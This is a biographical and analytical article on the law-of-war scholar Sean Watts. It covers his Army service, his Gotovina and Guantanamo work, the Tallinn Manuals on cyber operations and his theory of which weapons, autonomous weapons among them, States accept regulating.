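# Sean Watts: Army lawyer, law of war scholar and co-director of the Lieber Institute at West Point

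## Army service, legal training and the move to teaching

Sean Watts is an American law professor and retired Army officer who works on the law of war. He teaches at West Point, the US Military Academy, and co-directs its Lieber Institute for Law and Warfare. He helped draft both Tallinn Manuals on cyber operations and proposed a theory of why States accept legal limits on some weapons but not others. He now co-leads an international project to write a manual on artificial intelligence in war.

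Before becoming a scholar, Watts spent much of his Army career as a judge advocate, a military officer who serves as a lawyer. Some judge advocates work in courtrooms. One, whom Texas Tech University (2024) profiles for its military law program, was chief prosecutor at a large Army installation, argued appeals, and later taught at West Point. Others, including Watts at the start of his career, advise commanders on which targets they may attack and how they must treat prisoners.

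### The law of war

The law of war is the set of international rules on how the parties to a war may fight. Some of these rules come from treaties, chiefly the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their Additional Protocols of 1977, which bind the States that join them. The rest are custom, unwritten law that forms when States generally and consistently act in a certain way because they believe the law requires it, a belief lawyers call *opinio juris*. A practice that States follow only out of habit or convenience does not become law, however widespread it is.

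Three principles appear in both the treaties and customary law. Distinction requires fighters to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians. Proportionality forbids attacking even a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage the commander anticipates. The ban on unnecessary suffering protects enemy soldiers by forbidding weapons that aggravate their injuries without military purpose.

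In 2017, Watts testified under oath that only States can truly make international law. He said their conduct is better evidence of custom than their statements, although armies often hide what they do. He called the products of the International Committee of the Red Cross persuasive, but thought the lawyers who treat them as authoritative were wrong. Defense lawyers later attached his testimony to *Mr. al Hawsawi's Response to AE 617D / 620C* (2019), a filing at the Guantanamo military commission.

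### Fifteen years in the Army

Watts earned a degree in international affairs at the University of Colorado in 1992 and received his commission through Army R.O.T.C., the officer training program on college campuses. He served as an armor officer in a tank battalion, graduated from William & Mary Law School in 1999, and joined the Judge Advocate General's Corps, the Army's legal branch.

His official biographies credit him with fifteen years of active duty. JINSA's *LTC (Prof) Sean M. Watts, USA (ret.)*, a profile from a Washington defense policy institute, dates his time as a judge advocate to 1999–2007, which accounts for eight of those years. The other seven would have to go back to 1992, so the total is right only if it includes law school as well as his service in armor. It may well include law school, since the Army sends some serving officers there and Watts testified that he "transferred"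 from armor to the legal corps, but the biographies don't confirm this.

His first legal post was as an operational and international lawyer with the 2nd Infantry Division in Korea. He then returned to the Army Judge Advocate General's School for a master's degree in law, which he finished in 2004, and stayed for three years in its international law department. He first taught the Fourth Geneva Convention, which protects civilians in enemy hands, and the law on war crimes. The department also sent its instructors to teach at the State Department, the Justice Department and the CIA, and it published the handbook that judge advocates carry on operations.

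In 2005 the Army sent Watts to Kabul to teach the law of war and human rights law to the Afghan National Army and Ministry of Defense. Watts, then a major, and Captain Christopher Martin wrote the lead article in the May 2006 issue of The Army Lawyer, on lessons from the reform of Afghan military justice.

### Creighton and the reserves

Watts left active duty in 2007 to become a law professor at Creighton University in Omaha, Nebraska. Just Security's *Sean Watts*, a profile from those years, lists courses in constitutional law, federal courts, habeas corpus and military law, as well as the law of war and international criminal law. He later held a named chair in constitutional law, and won the school's Faculty Member of the Year award four times. He co-founded a summer program in international criminal law that took students from Nuremberg to the tribunals at The Hague.

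He stayed connected to the Army through ten years of reserve posts. About once a year he returned to the Judge Advocate General's School to teach, and he gave summer courses at West Point. The biographies agree on those two postings and on US Strategic Command. US Cyber Command appears in the Lieber Institute's *Prof Sean Watts* but not in Texas Tech University's *Sean Watts*, the University of Reading's *Professor Sean Watts* or Lawfare's *Sean Watts*. The entry deserves some credit because the Lieber Institute employs him and a cyber posting would fit his research, but it has only one source.

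### Reciprocity

In 2009 the *Harvard International Law Journal* published Watts's *Reciprocity and the Law of War*. Reciprocity means that one side's duty to follow a rule depends on the other side. Watts argued that the existing law of war grew out of rules that were contingent on reciprocity, and that reciprocity still strongly influences how States interpret and apply them. The usual modern view is that the law no longer depends on reciprocity, so a State must not abuse prisoners even if the enemy abuses the prisoners it holds.

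He split the idea into two components. The "obligational" component concerns whether a rule applies at all, and limits the law to conflicts between parties that have taken on parallel commitments. The Hague Convention of 1907 on land warfare, for example, applied only if every State in the war had joined it, so a single outsider could make it inapplicable for everyone. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 dropped that clause. Their members stay bound toward each other even if an outsider is also fighting, but are bound toward the outsider only if it accepts and applies the same rules.

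The second, "observational" component of reciprocity applies when the enemy breaks a rule that binds it. On Watts's account, the injured party may then suspend or end its own observance. One traditional form is the reprisal, an otherwise unlawful act meant to force the enemy to comply again. Treaties have greatly restricted reprisals. The 1949 Conventions forbid them against prisoners, the wounded and civilians in enemy hands. The First Additional Protocol of 1977 extended the ban to civilians generally, though the United States never ratified it and Britain attached a reservation on this point. What a State may do when its enemy breaks a rule therefore depends on the rule, on who would suffer, and on which treaties the State has joined.

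A critic could accept this history and still argue that reciprocity no longer applies. States promise in the first article of each Geneva Convention to respect it "in all circumstances", and the general law of treaties, which usually lets States suspend a treaty after a breach, makes an exception for provisions that protect people in humanitarian treaties. Watts answers that late twentieth-century instruments softened reciprocity but did not remove it. This is much easier to defend as a claim about how States behave than as one about what the law permits, since States might well consider the enemy's conduct even if every rule were unconditional on paper.

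In the article, Watts offered his framework as useful to reformers whether or not they approve of reciprocity. Mark Osiel's *The End of Reciprocity*, also published in 2009, addressed the moral question directly. It concluded that the law is incoherent about reciprocation as a remedy for breach, but right to reject both perfect reciprocity and total repudiation of the principle.

### The Gotovina defense

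Also in 2009, Watts joined a defense team at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, the United Nations war crimes court in The Hague. The case, *Gotovina et al.*, concerned Operation Storm, Croatia's August 1995 offensive that retook the Krajina region from Serb forces. His client was General Mladen Markač, who, according to Hinshaw & Culbertson's *Kuzmanovic Obtains Acquittal in International Criminal Tribunal* (2012), commanded Croatia's Special Police. No source credits Watts with a particular argument, but he testified that the team brought him on to advise on and help litigate law of war matters and command responsibility, the doctrine that can make a commander liable for subordinates' crimes.

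Croatian artillery had shelled Knin and other towns that held both military targets and civilians. Much of the case depended on whether the gunners were aiming at the military targets or the civilians, which the judges had to decide largely from where the shells landed. The Trial Chamber treated impacts within 200 meters of a known military target as consistent with an attack on that target, and impacts farther away as evidence of unlawful fire on the town itself. In April 2011 it sentenced General Ante Gotovina to 24 years in prison and Markač to 18.

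Military lawyers were alarmed because commanders elsewhere might be held to the same standard. Vukic (2012), in *Criticism of the April 2011 ICTY's Gotovina Decision*, reposted a commentary in which a group of experts warned that the judgment could become persuasive authority on targeting. Opinio Juris' *Significant Problems with the Gotovina Expert Report (Updated)* (2012) replied that the experts had misstated what the Trial Chamber held.

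On appeal, all five judges agreed that the trial judges had erred in deriving the 200-meter standard, but they disagreed about what remained of the case without it. *The International Criminal Tribunal for the Former Yugoslavia* (2013) records that the Appeals Chamber acquitted both generals on all counts, by a majority, on November 16, 2012. It is unclear whether Watts was still on the team by then. His biographies say he served from 2009 to 2011, but in 2017 he testified that he believed it was 2009 to 2012.

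### Testimony at Guantanamo

His other known role in a war crimes case was in the prosecution of Khalid Shaikh Mohammad and four other men for the September 11, 2001, attacks. The Military Commissions Act of 2009 lets a military commission try people who took part in or supported "hostilities" against the United States, or who were part of al Qaeda at the time of the offense. It defines hostilities as any conflict subject to the laws of war. Lawyers for one defendant, Mustafa al Hawsawi, argued that no such conflict existed until the United States invaded Afghanistan in October 2001, so the commission had no jurisdiction over him. Watts was their only witness on the point. The Military Commissions Trial Judiciary's *Ruling Regarding the Parties' Proposed Witnesses for the Hearing on Personal Jurisdiction* (2017), by the judge, Colonel James Pohl, allowed him to testify, and the prosecution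 accepted him as an expert without objection.

On December 7, 2017 Watts began his argument with the treaties. The 1949 Conventions contain one article on wars between a State and an armed group, and they do not define "armed conflict". Two working groups tried to define it and failed, and he suspected that agreement had required leaving the term vague. In the 1970s Colombia proposed that the government doing the fighting should decide whether it was in an armed conflict of this kind, but other States rejected the idea. In the 1990s the Yugoslavia tribunal's *Tadić* case supplied a test, which by Watts's account had become customary law by the end of the century and which he had himself taught to American judge advocates. The violence must reach a certain intensity, and the armed group must have a certain degree of organization. Both are questions of fact, so an armed group's declaration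 of war has no bearing on the result, nor does a president's description of an attack as a crime.

He used Kosovo to illustrate intensity. The tribunal dated the armed conflict there from April 22, 1998. Serbian forces and the Kosovo Liberation Army had fought with mortars and even helicopters before then, but some clashes were weeks apart, and after that date the gaps shrank to days.

Northern Ireland supported his argument less well. He cited an estimate of 6,000 shootings and 1,000 bombings in 1972 alone, and the British Army committed as many as 28,000 troops to a single operation, yet Britain always denied that it was in an armed conflict. If labels are irrelevant, that denial does not settle the question, and by Watts's own factors 1972 looks much like war. He conceded that this was possible but said he knew of no State that had reached that conclusion.

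He called al Qaeda's attacks up to and including September 11 "almost quintessentially sporadic". Long quiet periods separated them, and he knew of no exchanges of fire between the two sides' forces. On intensity alone, armed conflict therefore began in October 2001 at the earliest. He declined to assess how organized al Qaeda was, saying he didn't know enough about it.

Pohl, the judge, said Congress had clearly written the Act to cover this very case, and asked Watts whether it had then defined hostilities in a way that excluded it. Watts replied that "laws of war" presumably meant the international laws of war, and cited the canon that American courts should read statutes consistently with international law where they can. He accepted that on this reading the commission could not try acts from before the conflict began.

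In cross-examination the next day, prosecutors pressed Watts on the scale of the violence, asking whether the 1998 embassy bombings in East Africa, which killed 224 people, sounded intense. "In the common meaning of the word, it would be intense," he answered, but not in the technical one (Medill, *Lawyers make final arguments*, 2017). Prosecutors also asked whether such attacks could trigger a State's right of self-defense. Watts called the point disputed and said that an armed attack does not necessarily mean an armed conflict (Mirasola, *Last Week in the Military Commissions, 12/4-12/8*, 2017). In closing, prosecutor Clay Trivett praised Watts's learning and then told the judge that "ultimately, he doesn't get to decide" (Lawdragon, *Dispute About Inception of U.S. War with al Qaeda*, 2019).

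Pohl denied the motion on April 25, 2018. In his *AE 502BBBB Ruling* (2018), he mostly avoided Watts's analysis. He reasoned that the Act covers offenses committed "on, before or after September 11, 2001", so Congress cannot have meant a definition of hostilities that would exclude them, and that if this departs from custom, the later federal statute controls. He added that courts owe great deference to Congress and the President on when a conflict exists. He cited Watts once, in a footnote, for agreeing that the Supreme Court had found an armed conflict with al Qaeda in its 2006 *Hamdan* decision. That concession was of little use on the disputed question, which Pohl himself described as when the hostilities began.

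A successor judge applied the ruling to all five defendants on April 3, 2019. Sixteen days later, al Hawsawi's lawyers filed Watts's testimony again, this time on the question of how the commission should instruct the panel of officers who would decide guilt. Trivett had already acknowledged that the government would still have to prove hostilities to the panel at trial.

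## Work on the law of cyber operations, 2010 to 2024

In 2007 Estonia was the target of many cyber operations after its government moved a Soviet-era war memorial, and more occurred during the war between Russia and Georgia the next year. No treaty dealt specifically with such operations, and States had little interest in negotiating one. Lawyers therefore had to work out how rules written for guns and bombs applied to computer networks, and Watts, by then at Creighton, made this one of his main subjects.

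### The Tallinn Manuals

The Tallinn Manuals, two books written by experts, are the best-known attempt to restate existing law on cyber operations. They do not bind States. The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence, a research center in Tallinn, Estonia, invited the experts and supported them with money and logistics. NATO itself never endorsed the manuals, and the experts spoke only for themselves.

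The first Tallinn Manual appeared in 2013 and has 95 rules on the law of war and on when States may use force. Academics, former senior military lawyers and former legal advisers to non-governmental organizations wrote it over three years. The Red Cross, US Cyber Command and NATO sent non-voting observers. Tallinn Manual 2.0 followed in 2017 and added peacetime law. *The Tallinn Manual 2.0* (Jensen 2018), an overview by one of the manual's experts, covers topics including diplomatic law and the law of the sea. The expansion made sense because, according to Chatham House's *The Application of International Law to State Cyberattacks* (2019), the vast majority of cyberattacks between States are low-level intrusions that fall short of a use of force.

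In each manual, the experts had to agree unanimously on the wording of every rule, which had to state the law as it is, not as they wanted it to be (CESCUBE's *Revisiting Tallinn Manual 2.0 and Cyber Governance* explains the convention). The commentary under each rule gives their reasons and disagreements.

A lawyer who reads the rule on what counts as an "attack" without the commentary will think the law is more settled than the experts did. Many protections in the law of war, including the ban on targeting civilians, apply only to attacks, which the First Additional Protocol defines as acts of violence. Schmitt and Watts describe the first group of experts' views in *The Decline of International Humanitarian Law Opinio Juris* (2015). The experts widely agreed that an operation causing injury or physical damage is an attack, and that one causing mere inconvenience is not. Most thought that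 seriously impairing how a system functions could also be enough, but some did not. That majority split over cases in which the victim only has to reload the operating system.

According to the Lieber Institute, Watts helped draft both manuals between 2010 and 2016. The commentary reports majority and minority views without names, so readers cannot tell which side he took on any rule. Michael Schmitt, then a professor at the US Naval War College, edited both books and became a frequent co-author of Watts. The two now lead work on a manual on artificial intelligence that follows the Tallinn model. Watts also kept his ties with the Tallinn center and taught in its course on the law of cyber operations in 2021 (West Point AOG's *Professor Watts Leading the Way in Cyber Law*).

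### Who may take part in a cyber attack

In his first major cyber article, *Combatant Status and Computer Network Attack* (2010), Watts asked who counts as a combatant when the fighting happens on a network. He explained in a follow-up, *The notion of combatancy in cyber warfare* (2012), that combatant status determines whether an enemy may prosecute a person for warlike acts or deliberately target them, and partly determines how it must treat them if captured. Civilians who join the fighting lose their protection from attack while they do so and have no immunity from prosecution.

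The Third Geneva Convention sets four conditions for militias and volunteer groups. They must have a responsible commander, wear a fixed sign recognizable at a distance, carry their arms openly and obey the law of war. The second and third conditions assume that the enemy can see the fighter, which makes little sense for a programmer on another continent. For network attacks, Watts proposed asking instead whether the person acts with a State's sanction. He argued that this test fitted existing law and emerging State practice, and that it might settle the status of other people who fight remotely.

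Under Watts's test, a civilian programmer whom a government assigns to disable enemy radar could be a combatant without wearing a uniform, but a volunteer who joins in from home without any government's authorization could not. A visible sign also protects other civilians by letting the enemy tell them apart from fighters, whereas the enemy usually can't check who has a government's authorization. The test therefore seems to work better after capture, when a prisoner can produce evidence of authorization, than when an officer is deciding whom to target.

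In a 2010 blog post with the same title, Watts introduced the article with an anonymous 1921 essay, whose author thought that efforts to develop the laws of war were misplaced because law could never keep up with invention. Watts called the essay "stunningly prescient", though in his own article he tried to show that an old legal category could still be useful.

### When a small operation is unlawful intervention

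Most cyber operations take place outside any war, so the question of combatant status does not arise. Watts contributed a chapter on low-intensity network attacks and self-defense to *International Law and the Changing Character of War* (2011). In 2014 he turned to the rule against intervention, which can make an operation unlawful even if it falls well short of a use of force.

Customary law forbids States to intervene in one another's affairs. Under the standard account, which comes from the International Court of Justice's 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment, an intervention is unlawful if it involves coercion and concerns something the target State is entitled to decide for itself, such as its political system or foreign policy. Chatham House notes that a group of government experts at the United Nations has accepted that the rule applies to cyber operations.

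An operation's size does not determine whether it deprives a country of a choice. Changing a few files on a vote-counting server could do so, while stealing millions of government documents normally takes only information. Publishing the stolen documents to sway an election is harder to classify, since voters remain free to ignore them.

A non-coercive intrusion might still violate the target's sovereignty. Chatham House found it unclear whether every unauthorized intrusion does so or only those above some threshold. Britain denies that sovereignty is a separate rule at all, according to the European Society of International Law (ESIL). If Britain is right, an operation that is neither forcible nor coercive breaks neither the ban on force nor the ban on intervention, so the legality of operations that don't use force depends largely on how coercion is defined.

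### The cost of States' silence

In their 2015 article, Schmitt and Watts asked why private experts were doing so much of this work. States' expressions of *opinio juris* help form customary law and guide how old treaties apply to new circumstances. But States had largely stopped publishing considered views on the law of war, and other bodies were filling the gap.

Their leading example was the International Committee of the Red Cross's study of customary law. The committee spent ten years on it, consulted more than 150 experts and published 161 rules in 2005. The United States responded in a 22-page letter, in which it examined only four of the rules and avoided core subjects such as attack and detention. It promised more comments but had provided none eight years later. Courts and commentators kept citing the study because nobody had produced a comparable work.

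The committee's guidance on civilians who take a direct part in fighting had a similar history. It treats someone who assembles a roadside bomb as participating only indirectly, so soldiers may not attack that person for doing so. Critics consider the bomb-maker a lawful target, and a group of experts left the project in its final months. The guidance still entered military training in several NATO countries and influenced the alliance's rules of engagement in Afghanistan. The US government had long disagreed with parts of it but had not published its own position as a statement of law.

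Schmitt and Watts understood why governments keep quiet. Military practice is often secret, agencies disagree, and a State may want to see how a technology develops before committing itself. Cyber operations add a dilemma, especially for the United States, which has powerful cyber forces and a society that depends on vulnerable networks. Permissive rules would free its forces to attack but would also expose its own civilians. Schmitt and Watts nevertheless thought such reasons "overrated", because the law develops whether or not States take part.

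They identified four questions on which States should take a public position. One was whether an exchange conducted entirely by computer can be an armed conflict. The Tallinn experts had disagreed about whether the Stuxnet worm's damage to Iranian centrifuges would qualify, assuming another State was responsible. When the opponent is an armed group, the *Tadić* test also requires the group to be organized, and it's unclear whether people who have never met and coordinate only online would count as organized. Another question was the meaning of "attack", because of the same problems the Tallinn experts had encountered.

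The other two questions are who may be targeted and what care commanders must take. It is uncertain whether a contractor who maintains an enemy's military network, or a programmer who writes malware that the enemy later happens to use, has joined the fighting. Commanders must also take feasible precautions to limit harm to civilians, which is difficult when military and civilian traffic share the same cables and few officers understand where the effects of an operation will spread.

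Mačák, in *From Cyber Norms to Cyber Rules* (2017), also found States extremely reluctant to commit themselves on controversial questions of cyber law, so the factual part of the complaint is well supported. It is harder to know whether a fuller American reply would have reduced the influence of the Red Cross study. The warning is also somewhat ironic, because Schmitt and Watts belonged to the group that had written the most influential private manual on the subject, as they noted in the article.

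### An attack through another State's servers

The two men next looked at private actors in *Beyond State-Centrism* (2016). In *A Cyber Duty of Due Diligence* (2017), Watts and Eric Jensen, a law professor at Brigham Young University and fellow Tallinn expert, took up a closely related problem: a victim can often tell where an attack came through but not who launched it.

Suppose that someone runs an online campaign inciting violence in State A, severe enough to coerce its political decisions. Investigators trace the campaign to servers in State B and can get no further. B did not launch it. (Jensen and Watts used a third State as the hidden culprit, but A doesn't know that.)

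A State is responsible under international law only for breaches of its obligations that are attributable to it, for example because its own agencies acted or because private hackers followed its instructions or worked under its effective control. Traffic passing through its territory is not enough. So without a duty of due diligence, B has done nothing unlawful. A can protest, ask for help, or take unfriendly steps that break no obligation, such as some kinds of sanctions. It cannot take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make another State stop breaking the law, because B has committed no breach and A cannot identify the culprit. If A takes countermeasures on a guess and is wrong, it has itself broken international law.

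Under the Tallinn 2.0 version of the duty of due diligence, a State must take all feasible measures to end cyber operations from its territory that affect other States' rights and have serious adverse consequences for them. The duty applies if B knows of the operation or should have known, but B need not monitor its networks for one. A can therefore notify B about the servers. If B can shut them down but does nothing, B is in breach, and A may take countermeasures against it without learning who was behind the campaign.

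A might break into the servers and stop the traffic. It might also suspend landing rights a treaty gives B's airlines, since a countermeasure does not have to concern the same subject as the breach. A must first demand that B act. A's response must be proportionate, and it may not use force or seek to punish B. A should also choose measures it can reverse once B complies.

This seems to solve A's problem, but Jensen and Watts feared that it might make matters worse. More duties would mean more breaches, giving States more occasions to retaliate lawfully. If the duty grew to include monitoring, developing countries that lacked the technology could find themselves in breach, and richer States could take measures against them. The real attacker would escape and could move to servers in another poorly policed country. States that got used to self-help might also lose interest in building shared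 institutions.

They also worried that countermeasures could weaken officials' habit of obeying the law. Officials who usually follow a rule without thinking must consciously decide to break it when they plan a countermeasure, and may find the next breach easier. As a warning, they cited the interrogation methods devised for Guantanamo, which spread to places where their use was plainly unlawful.

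The strongest of these objections is rerouting, because it would occur even under the limited duty. State A could make State B comply and still suffer the same harm through State C. The objection about habit is weaker because it applies to every countermeasure, and the authors admitted that nobody knows how large the effect is. The objection about monitoring is also weaker, because it concerns a duty that the Tallinn experts had rejected.

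Jensen and Watts also called the law of due diligence "thinly supported" and advised States to allege breaches cautiously, although both had helped produce a manual that presents the duty as existing law. They returned to the subject in *Due Diligence and the US Defend Forward Cyber Strategy* (2020), on the American policy of countering cyber harm at its origin. The duty could help justify such operations, but the United States would also owe it to other States. In *Cyber Due Diligence* (2021) they still found it unclear whether States, particularly the United States, accepted the duty. Several other States, including France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands, have declared it binding.

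### Whether States follow the manuals

Dan Efrony and Yuval Shany made the best-known criticism of the Tallinn project in *A Rule Book on the Shelf?* (2018). They examined eleven cyber operations from the years after the first manual appeared to see whether States had accepted its rules. They found it unclear whether States were ready to accept them, and noted that governments differed in how much legal certainty they wanted. But they thought a growing need to respond jointly to attacks might make States more receptive.

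If governments treat a supposed rule as optional, it may not be custom, and the experts may have misjudged the law, however carefully they argued. One reply is that the manuals describe the law at a particular time. *Lex Lata Comes with a Date*, Boer's response to Efrony and Shany, opens with a statement that the goal was to say what the law was in June 2012. A description can be accurate for its date even if States later ignore it, but it then becomes outdated. Rebecca Ingber offered a different defense in *Interpretation Catalysts in Cyberspace* (2017), crediting the Tallinn process with pushing States to consider the rules and develop them further.

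Statements governments have published since then give Ingber's view some support. Most States that have taken a public position accept that sovereignty applies in cyberspace, although Britain disputes its legal effect. Israel counts a cyber operation as an attack only if it causes physical damage. France also counts any operation that stops a target from providing its service, even temporarily and reversibly. Australia asks whether the operation reaches the same threshold as a physical attack, which leaves the hard cases unresolved.

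Shutting down a civilian telephone network for a day without damaging it would be an attack in the French view, and therefore forbidden, but not in the Israeli one. Bobenrieth and Watts (2024), in *US military legal doctrine and the emerging wartime cyber environment*, observe that States have adopted many views from Tallinn 2.0, including some that only a minority of its experts held. Governments seem to be choosing the views they prefer from the manual, and the experts' disagreement over lost functionality has become a disagreement between States. This disagreement kept NATO from addressing the definition of attack in a recent joint publication.

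### What American doctrine leaves open

American military lawyers rely mainly on the Defense Department's *Law of War Manual*, which first appeared in 2015. It is more than 1,200 pages long, but its cyber chapter has only about fifteen. The department has updated the manual three times without changing the substance of that chapter. Watts and Emily Bobenrieth, a judge advocate who teaches at the Army's legal school, argue that the chapter was a reasonable start but is no longer good enough.

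Their argument begins with the Army's plan to use cyber operations as a routine part of combat, alongside artillery and air strikes. The Army also expects to scatter its headquarters, because large command posts give off electronic signals that help an enemy find them. The President or the defense secretary now generally holds authority over offensive cyber operations, but it will probably have to move down to smaller units, whose lawyers will often be generalists. At a 2017 exercise, a lawyer less than a year out of law school spent three weeks as the only attorney advising a corps-level operations center.

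Such a lawyer would first need to know which operations are attacks. The manual provides no positive test for cyberspace, though it does not treat operations with only temporary or reversible effects as attacks. Units may direct such operations even at civilians if military necessity requires it. A 2023 Army publication adds to the confusion by telling forces to "attack" enemy data and networks, and by using the word for jamming and manipulation that may not legally be attacks. Bobenrieth and Watts want criteria for identifying attacks that are specific to cyber operations.

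They also want the department to clarify whether the duty to take precautions covers cyber operations that are not attacks. The chapter refers broadly to "cyber operations", but they favor a narrow reading, partly because both of its examples involve attacks and because its wording is that commanders "should", rather than "must", take precautions.

Other rules still apply to cyber operations that fall below the threshold of an attack. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid a force to destroy or seize enemy property unless the necessities of war imperatively demand it. The authors suggest that locking an enemy out of its data could reasonably count as seizure, in which case mere convenience would not justify it. They want guidance on what destruction, seizure, control and property mean when the property is data or software.

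Finally, Bobenrieth and Watts ask the United States to say whether it thinks customary law includes any form of the First Additional Protocol's duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians in military operations. The United States is not a party to the Protocol. Britain applies the duty even to troop movements, while others confine it to attacks. On most of these points, Bobenrieth and Watts identify the gap without saying how the department should fill it, which is consistent with Watts's view that States should make such choices themselves.

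## Which weapons can be regulated: the 2015 theory and autonomous weapons

States agreed to ban blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used one in combat, but repeated attempts to ban submarines failed. In *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, Watts (2015) tried to explain why some efforts to restrict weapons won quick and lasting agreement while others failed despite long, well-funded campaigns. He surveyed efforts to restrict weapons from poison and the crossbow to cluster bombs and nuclear arms, and argued that much depends on the weapon itself. He called a weapon "regulation-tolerant" if States have tended to accept specific legal limits on it, and "regulation-resistant" if they have tended to refuse.

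### General principles and Article 36 reviews

The law of war limits weapons through general principles and specific rules. The general principles, such as distinction and the ban on unnecessary suffering, apply to every weapon, including those invented after States accepted the principles. The specific rules, mostly in treaties, each deal with one weapon or one family of weapons, and States have to agree to each rule separately.

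Governments apply the principles to new weapons mainly through their own legal reviews. Under Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol, a State that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Article 36 does not require the State to publish the result. The United States never joined the Protocol but reviews new weapons under its own military regulations.

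Watts thought the principles too vague to restrain States much. The 1874 Brussels Declaration prohibited weapons "calculated to cause" unnecessary suffering, which seems to cover only weapons whose designers intended that result. The English translation of the 1899 Hague Regulations uses "of a nature to cause", which could also cover weapons that cause such suffering without being designed to. He found no explanation for the change. Two government lawyers reviewing the same weapon could therefore reach opposite conclusions in good faith.

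Software that keeps learning is harder to review because it may not behave as it did when the lawyers examined it. GCSP's article *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, which the Lieber Institute first published, uses reviews of cyber weapons as a guide to when such software needs another review. The book *International Law and Weapons Review* argues that Article 36 is broad enough to cover autonomous weapons, but that its limits depend on how States interpret it.

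### The six traits

Watts still considered the principles the main predictors of whether States would accept a ban, but they do not explain every case. Incendiary weapons, for example, cause terrible burns, yet armies may still lawfully use them against enemy troops. He therefore looked for traits of the weapons themselves that had affected the outcome, and found six.

He thought effectiveness was probably the most important, and divided it into access to the enemy and the power to win. Flame weapons give access because they reach soldiers in trenches and bunkers as few other weapons can. Campaigners fought hard to outlaw them, but won only limits on their use where civilians are concentrated. Aircraft are another example. In 1899 States banned dropping explosives from balloons for five years. When they renewed the ban in 1907, France, Germany, Japan and Russia did not ratify it, and later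 rules governed what aircraft may bomb rather than the aircraft themselves.

Nuclear weapons are his main example of the power to win. When France and Britain joined the First Additional Protocol, they declared that its new rules did not cover nuclear weapons, and the United States took the same position when it signed. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that using them would generally violate the law of war, but it did not definitively decide whether they are unlawful in themselves. A 2017 treaty bans them for its members, but none of those members has nuclear weapons, so the treaty fits the theory well. Poison gas, by contrast, could blow back on the army that released it, and it did not win the First World War for either side. States banned its use in 1925.

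A weapon's novelty alone is a poor predictor of whether States will regulate it. Watts borrowed from the historian Robert O'Connell the idea that soldiers prefer weapons with a familiar ancestry. The missile descends from the catapult shot and the cruiser from the trireme, and militaries accepted both readily. Submarines and gas had no such ancestors and met early hostility. But States also rejected early limits on submarines and nuclear weapons.

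Deployment is the extent to which armies have acquired a weapon and built it into their operations. States have been more willing to ban weapons they do not yet have, as with blinding lasers. The US Army reportedly had at least ten laser weapons in development at the time, but they seem to have been meant mainly to defeat optical sensors, not to blind people. Once a weapon is widespread, States usually refuse a ban but sometimes accept rules on its use. Watts called the link between non-deployment and tolerance of regulation "tenuous", because States are unlikely to field a weapon that obviously breaks the law.

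His fourth trait is medical compatibility, meaning whether army doctors can treat the wounds by their usual methods. Surgeons use X-rays to find metal fragments, but plastic ones do not show up, and States readily banned weapons that injure mainly with fragments X-rays cannot detect. States have mostly not banned ordinary bullets and shell fragments, which cause wounds that field surgeons know how to treat. Watts credited this trait with "impressive predictive value" but then described weapons that cause unusual wounds as only "marginally more tolerant" of regulation. The weaker wording is easier to defend because the trait overlaps heavily with the principle of unnecessary suffering.

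A disruptive weapon threatens whoever is strongest. The medieval Church's Lateran Council banned the crossbow, and Watts thought a wish to protect mounted nobles was the better explanation. The ban never worked. Britain had similar reasons to oppose submarines, which threatened its navy, and it also failed. Watts therefore counted disruptiveness as an especially strong sign of resistance to regulation. Poison seems to be an exception, because States accepted a ban even though a single assassin could use it to kill a ruler. His explanation was that poison disrupted politics more than battle.

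The last trait, notoriety, makes regulation easier. Landmines were effective and armies had them in great numbers, so by most of the other traits a ban should have failed. But civil society groups spent years documenting the harm to civilians, and a treaty banning anti-personnel mines followed in 1997, though the United States, Russia and China did not join it.

### Watts's reservations

Watts accepted that politics, culture, religion, timing and even personalities could outweigh all of a weapon's traits. The traits can also conflict, and he gave no fixed weights for balancing them. Poison's disruptiveness, for example, should make States resist a ban, but public revulsion and the trouble doctors have treating poisoning should make them accept one.

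Because the theory doesn't weight its traits, it is hard to prove wrong. Someone who already knows how a campaign ended can usually find a trait that explains it, and Watts derived the traits from the same cases they are meant to explain. A fair test would need to forecast how a campaign will end.

At least one consideration is also missing from the six traits: whether outsiders can verify compliance. A government that cannot check on its rivals has a good reason to refuse a ban. The Hoover Institution attributes much of the strength of today's ban on chemical weapons to a 1993 treaty, which extended the ban to production and possession and created an international body to inspect for violations.

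Watts's most useful reservation is that a weapon may be hard to ban even though its use can still be limited. Incendiaries are an example, and so were landmines before 1997. Anyone forecasting whether a weapon will be regulated should therefore specify whether they mean a ban or limits on use.

### The 2016 forecast

Watts made such a forecast the following year in *Autonomous weapons* (Watts, 2016). He applied the six traits to weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator, and found signs of both tolerance and resistance to regulation. On balance he thought resistance prevailed, citing in particular uncertainty about the weapons' effectiveness. He thought States were unlikely "in the immediate future" to accept either a preemptive ban or a specific regulation that enough of them would ratify to matter.

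This is hard to reconcile with his earlier article, where he wrote that "minimally or questionably effective" weapons were often quite susceptible to regulation. If States were willing to give up weapons whose value they doubted, doubt about autonomous weapons should have helped the campaign against them.

One way to reconcile the two positions is to distinguish weapons that have proved disappointing from those that nobody has properly tried. After 1918 governments knew roughly what gas could do and could give it up without losing much. In 2016 they did not know whether autonomous weapons would be marginal or decisive, so signing a ban could mean losing something valuable. This matches the "wait and see" attitude that Watts had already noticed toward new military technology. But States banned blinding lasers in 1995, when those were also untried, so uncertainty does not always produce resistance.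 It may do so only when governments think the possible gain is very large.

### A second scoring, in 2020

In 2020 Reeves, Alcala and McCarthy, three members of West Point's law department, went through the same traits in *Challenges in Regulating Lethal Autonomous Weapons Under International Law* and concluded that attempts to regulate autonomous weapons might well fail.

Their clearest reason was the weapons' effectiveness. Autonomous weapons could react faster than people, operate for long periods, enter places too dangerous for soldiers, and keep fighting when communications with their operators were poor. The United States argued that they might also aim more accurately and so spare civilians. States able to build such weapons would therefore have little reason to limit them.

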